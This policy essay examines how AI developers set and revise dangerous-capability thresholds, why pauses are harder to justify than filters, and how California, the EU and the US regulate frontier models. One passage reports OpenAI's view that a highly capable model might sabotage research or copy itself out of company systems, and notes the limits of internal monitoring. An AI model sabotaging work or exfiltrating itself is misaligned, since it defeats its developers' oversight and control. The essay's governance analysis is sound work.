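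Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company's hacking test came close to its ceiling. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, up from six for the previous generation, and was above the alert threshold. Google DeepMind had expected the test to approach its ceiling and had already developed 13 new challenges with an outside partner, each simulating a complete attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and the company concluded that the model was below the critical level.

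This is an unusually clear case of a developer having the next test ready in time, but the evidence was still limited. If the 13 challenges are a random sample of such attacks, a model that could solve a fifth of all such attacks would still fail all 13 challenges about 5% of the time.

In biology, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. At first, Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but it did so after further analysis. The company then revised its framework to focus more on the harm a model would add in the real world. Under the revised rules, Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold, although it scored significantly higher than earlier models on LAB-Bench and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test.

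The revision may well be an improvement, given how poorly question sets predict what novices achieve in a laboratory. But a model that seemed at least as capable got a lower rating because Google DeepMind had changed its rules. The lower rating had little practical effect because the company kept its biology safeguards as a precaution. If the safeguard had been a pause, the revision would have determined whether the company could release the model.

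Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company move an alert threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level. The company may also consider what competitors have released. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if an equally capable public model has few safeguards. That can be true of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

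### Why a pause is harder to justify

The economics of these decisions are simple. If a model has a probability p of being dangerous, a safeguard costs C, and it would prevent harm worth B if the model is dangerous, the safeguard is worth its cost when

p > C / B

Suppose B is $10 billion, a filter costs $50 million, and a delay costs $2 billion. The filter is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.5%, and the delay only if it is above 20%. If the best available tests leave a 5% chance, the developer should install the filter and release the model without delay. A better test would change the decision about the filter only if it lowered the estimate below 0.5%, but it could easily change the decision about the delay, because it might raise the estimate to 50%. Slow test-building therefore does the most damage when the safeguard is expensive.

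These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on B. If a dangerous model would cause $1 trillion of harm, the delay is worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%. Two people who agree about a test result can still disagree about pausing because they expect different amounts of harm.

Another difference is that a filter can run for a year while evaluators build a better test, whereas a developer that pauses until it can rule out danger has to wait that whole year. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizon would grow tenfold in that year. The developer might also wait in vain, since no test will rule out danger if the model is dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* offered an alternative to pausing in 2024. If safeguards weren't ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as building more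 precise tests.

Filters on users' conversations also do little to reduce dangers inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged in February that a model with High hacking ability might be able to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems if it could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no robust test of that second ability and relied on substitutes. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability and decided its framework didn't require the full safeguards for internal use.

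This reverses OpenAI's reasoning for the public release, where it added safeguards because it couldn't rule out danger. Inside the company, it held some safeguards back because it had no evidence of danger. It did monitor its staff's use of the model, though only after the fact, and said it was working on stronger measures. One plausible reason is that strict internal controls would slow the company's own research.

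The less burdensome safeguards are also becoming standard. By August 2026, OpenAI was rating its updated ChatGPT models, including the default for free users, as High in both biology and hacking. The High rating no longer distinguishes the most dangerous models from the rest, so the harder decisions now concern the Critical level above it. OpenAI has already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking.

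### Which result would change the decision?

Critics complained in 2025 that developers published high scores on dangerous-capability evaluations and then called their models safe, without saying which scores would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI's rule for hacking partly addresses this complaint. The GPT-5.3-Codex card identifies the three tests that mattered and explains that passing all of them led to the High rating. For one biology test, OpenAI also gives an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

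OpenAI discusses the three hacking tests but doesn't give numerical pass marks or say what evidence would lead it to withdraw the rating. On a set of 350 virology questions, it compared its models with a human average of 40% in July 2025 and with an expert median of 22.1% in February 2026, but neither figure establishes what score would be dangerous.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework is less specific. Its alert thresholds may draw on test results, expert opinion and other information, so outsiders can't predict what would set off an alert. Anthropic said in July that it couldn't yet give much advance detail about the tests it would use. The criticism therefore still largely holds.

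An inconclusive test result matters more when a developer decides that a safeguard is unnecessary than when it adds one as a precaution, because a developer that adds one has already done what a worse result would have required. OpenAI, for example, defines the High level of AI self-improvement as the ability of a capable mid-career research engineer, and it ruled out that level for GPT-5.3-Codex. It cited two tests on which the model did about as well as its predecessors or slightly worse. Those results suggest the model hadn't improved much at such work, but readers can't tell from them how far below the threshold it was.

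A promise to add safeguards unless danger is ruled out is therefore only as strong as the developer's standard for ruling it out. Anthropic's staff survey met Anthropic's standard, but METR probably would not have accepted the survey without other evidence.

### What can governments act on?

Lawmakers have mostly avoided writing test scores into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. The law leaves the choice of tests and thresholds to the developer.

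The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations and to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. They also agree to leave a safety margin for errors, such as failing to draw out a model's full ability, and to restrict or hold back a model if they can't show that its risks are acceptable. This comes close to a legal requirement to act unless danger is ruled out. A developer whose model has reached the ceiling of every test would struggle to show that the model is below the next risk level.

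The United States has concentrated on early access. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls the same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

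Thirty days is long enough to run most existing tests, including METR's task suite, but not to build a new one. Even the Zero Energy range took five months to build. Government evaluators can use the thirty days only if they already have tests that the new model doesn't solve completely, so they must pay to build those tests long before they know which model they will test.

If OpenAI's experience is typical, the window is also too short to build major safeguards. If the government found a serious danger on day 20 and the developer had no safeguards ready, the remaining choices would be to delay the release, restrict access or accept the risk.

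### Compute as a trigger

Measuring training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, doesn't require building tests. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it has no ceiling for models to reach. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. Both laws use compute to decide which developers have to assess their models, not whether a model is dangerous.

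Even for that purpose, the limits may be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier, but they fall outside California's definition of a frontier model if the state counts compute the way Kaplan does. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, so regulators need figures from developers.

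Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that dangerous capabilities could arise without more compute, through better algorithms or improvements after training. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. A fixed compute limit would then miss models as dangerous as the ones it once covered. Lawmakers could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would cover more small developers and more models that pose little danger.

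Regulators could instead compare new models with older ones. If a developer has already failed to rule out danger for one model, a law could require similar safeguards for any later model that performs at least as well on a broad set of existing tests. This would work well for open models and slower competitors, which tend to reach the leaders' level within months, and regulators wouldn't need a new test for each one. It would miss a model that is average overall but unusually good at one dangerous task. It also wouldn't work for the first model to reach each new level, because there would be no earlier model to compare it with.
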